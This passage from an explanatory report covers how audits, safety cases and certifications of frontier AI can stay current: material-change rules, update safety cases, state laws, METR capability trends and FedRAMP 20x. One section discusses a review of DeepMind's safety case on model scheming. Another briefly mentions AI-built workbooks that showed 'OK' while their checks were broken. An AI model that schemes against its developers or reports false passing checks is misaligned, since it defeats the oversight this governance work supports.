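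The bank's forecast has one use and few parts that change. Companies that build *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems, often change their models, safeguards and surrounding software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check these companies' safety and security claims. It warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

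They would therefore review faster-changing matters more often. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance, safety culture and security, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident could prompt a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including the system's configuration and its responses to customers' programs.

Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model, and which changes count as material. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had examined the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to seek an amendment to its certificate.

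Defining a material change is the hard part. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditors have thresholds for this and that frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. For example, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code to keep answers short. A rule that covered only new model versions would have missed this change because the model was the same. A rule that covered every new instruction would have caught it, along with many harmless edits. A rule based on measured results would have caught it only if the company ran the right tests, and its early tests showed no harm.

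### Safety cases that change with the system

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a pattern for keeping one current. After each update, the developer has to support a new claim, that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U", with four things:

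- evidence that the update went through a formal change procedure, including a way to reverse it
- a comparison showing no statistically significant decline from the previous version or from another suitable system
- safety measurements that stay within limits set beforehand
- a record of who checked and approved the revised case

The comparison can miss a real decline. Suppose a safeguard blocked 90 of 100 dangerous requests before an update and 85 of 100 afterwards. That drop is not statistically significant, so the update would pass, although the safeguard may well have become worse. A smaller test would make passing even easier. A non-inferiority test, like the one for the intensive-care alarm, is safer. The developer should also compare each version with the original, as the FDA recommends for devices.

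Lee and colleagues' case study of an AI system that scores government tenders uses a different pattern, so it provides no evidence of how well this one works in practice.

#### The review of Google DeepMind's case

An argument can't stay current if nobody has said exactly which system it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming* (covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend).

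The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. They also could not tell where the model would be used, since "internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether the case would still apply if the model were given a new tool or another department were given access.

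The case also had no stated period of validity. In its separate description of the model, DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold in one round of tests, models developed before the next round would stay below the dangerous level. Barrett and colleagues objected that some abilities that would undermine the case, such as *situational awareness* (a model's understanding of its own circumstances), also make a product more useful. The developer is therefore working to increase them.

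They asked developers to state how long a safety case holds and what would end it. The triggers should include model updates, jumps in capability and wider deployment, with measurable limits where possible. The developer should also explain how it would notice any of these.

It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or published it only as research. If it was only research, a missing expiry date matters much less. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a release decision and described the gaps as typical of the field.

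### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but allows 72 hours for an incident report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

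SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. As with audit certificates, when this duty applies depends on what counts as "substantially modified". The law does not require developers to obtain approval for a model, so a change can make a published document out of date without ending anyone's permission to operate.

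The duty to justify changes addresses a weakness in companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had become weaker between versions. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a lowered standard.

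The law's fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework may have less effect than their size suggests. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and phrases such as "may consider" are hard to violate. The median framework scored 18%.

Incident reports also prompt a new review of a system, but only after something has gone wrong. An annual audit happens whether or not there has been an incident, but it leaves a year between reviews.

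#### How much can change in a year

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure AI progress by *time horizon* for the evaluator METR. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. They report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software work. If that rate held, the growth between yearly audits would be

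2^(12/3.6) = 2^3.33 ≈ 10

The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If that figure grew tenfold in a year, it would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At the same rate, it would grow by about 80% even in the three months that Barrett and colleagues spent on their review.

The growth rate appears fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put a year's growth between roughly eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons are less certain, since one kind of systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis also could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

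The trend describes each new generation of models. A model that its developer leaves unchanged does not become ten times as capable, so an audit of it could hold for longer. But the Illinois audits cover developers, which keep releasing new models. An auditor's finding that employees can safely report concerns may remain true all year, while a finding that the company's safeguards can contain its best model may need checking again at the next release.

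### FedRAMP 20x

The US government has begun to replace written evidence with automated checks in FedRAMP, its programme for certifying the security of cloud services. Providers used to describe their security in a large written package, but under the new process, FedRAMP 20x, software tests much of that security directly. For example, a provider could have software confirm that every administrator account requires a second proof of identity, instead of describing its login policy.

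The programme calls the capabilities it checks *Key Security Indicators*. According to FedRAMP, the first pilot offered successful providers a 12-month authorisation for low-impact uses, so the approval had an expiry date. By August 2025, 26 providers had joined. FedRAMP (2025) noted that its former approval board had processed fewer than 26 services in its last four years combined, although joining a pilot is easier than passing one.

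The second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and covered moderate-impact uses. It added continuing validation, shared monitoring with the agencies that use a service, and notices of significant changes (FedRAMP, 2025). FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions. The first group, limited to three providers, received authorisations on 6 March, and six more providers had theirs by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026).

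The programme completed its rules in June, according to *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in the autumn the AI company Perplexity became the first to gain certification under the full process in Class C, the class closest to the old moderate level.

According to Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation*, a vendor's summary, providers must run automated checks at least every seven days for low-impact systems and every three days for moderate-impact ones. They must check anything that software can't test at least every three months. If a check fails, they must treat the failure as a security weakness and repair it, not just explain it in the next report.

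FedRAMP has also kept the fixed review. From 1 January 2027, an annual independent assessment must cover every indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

Participants liked the speed and no longer had to rush to finish paperwork before an audit. Assessors valued working with providers throughout, but were unsure how deeply to test. These results show that providers can produce automated evidence and that the government can act on it, but not yet whether the certified services are more secure.

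### Objections to continuous review

Continuous review costs money. One round of reviewing DeepMind's case took about four person-months, and few organisations could repeat that after every update. Srivastava accepts that nobody knows how much work it takes to maintain his records at scale. Organisations can avoid much of the work by repeating only the tests that a change affects. They can also automate checks, and FedRAMP found that providers could build its checks into tools they already used. For the bank, regrading 300 notes a month is cheap, but paying credit officers to grade a new set is expensive, so it should do that only when a trigger requires it.

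Frequent checks also produce false alarms, and people who see too many stop paying attention. Suppose again that chance alone changes 5% of an unchanged model's grades. If the bank set its alarm at 22 differences out of 300, each check would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm. With monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 45%. With daily checks, the bank could expect about 18 false alarms a year.

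Raising the limit to 30 would remove nearly all the false alarms but would miss smaller changes. If an update raised the rate of differing grades from 5% to 8%, a monthly check would catch it about 70% of the time with a limit of 22, but only about one time in eight with a limit of 30. The bank can use both limits. At 22 differences, software repeats the check and an analyst looks at the results. At 30, the owner suspends the forecast. Srivastava adds that if there are more alarms than staff can examine, someone senior has to be told, because an alarm that nobody examines provides no protection.

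A dashboard can also become one more document, and a director who glances at a row of green lights each month may know less than one who reads a memo properly once a year. The lights can be wrong too, as they were in the AI-built workbooks that displayed "OK" while some of their checks were broken. FedRAMP's second pilot suggests a partial remedy. Reviews went faster when providers defined exactly what would count as a failure and when the independent assessor had read the code behind the checks. The bank's validators should do the same, and their quarterly challenge test should turn at least one light red.

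The last objection is that if software renews an approval every day that no alarm sounds, nobody may ever have decided that the system should keep running, whereas a memo signed by a committee makes clear who is responsible and when they decided. Under Srivastava's rules, software can report that evidence has expired, but a named authority has to decide what to do about it, and an approval no longer counts once its expiry date has passed. Under the bank's draft, the committee would therefore have to look at six months of results and sign again to keep the forecast running in June, even after an uneventful winter and spring.
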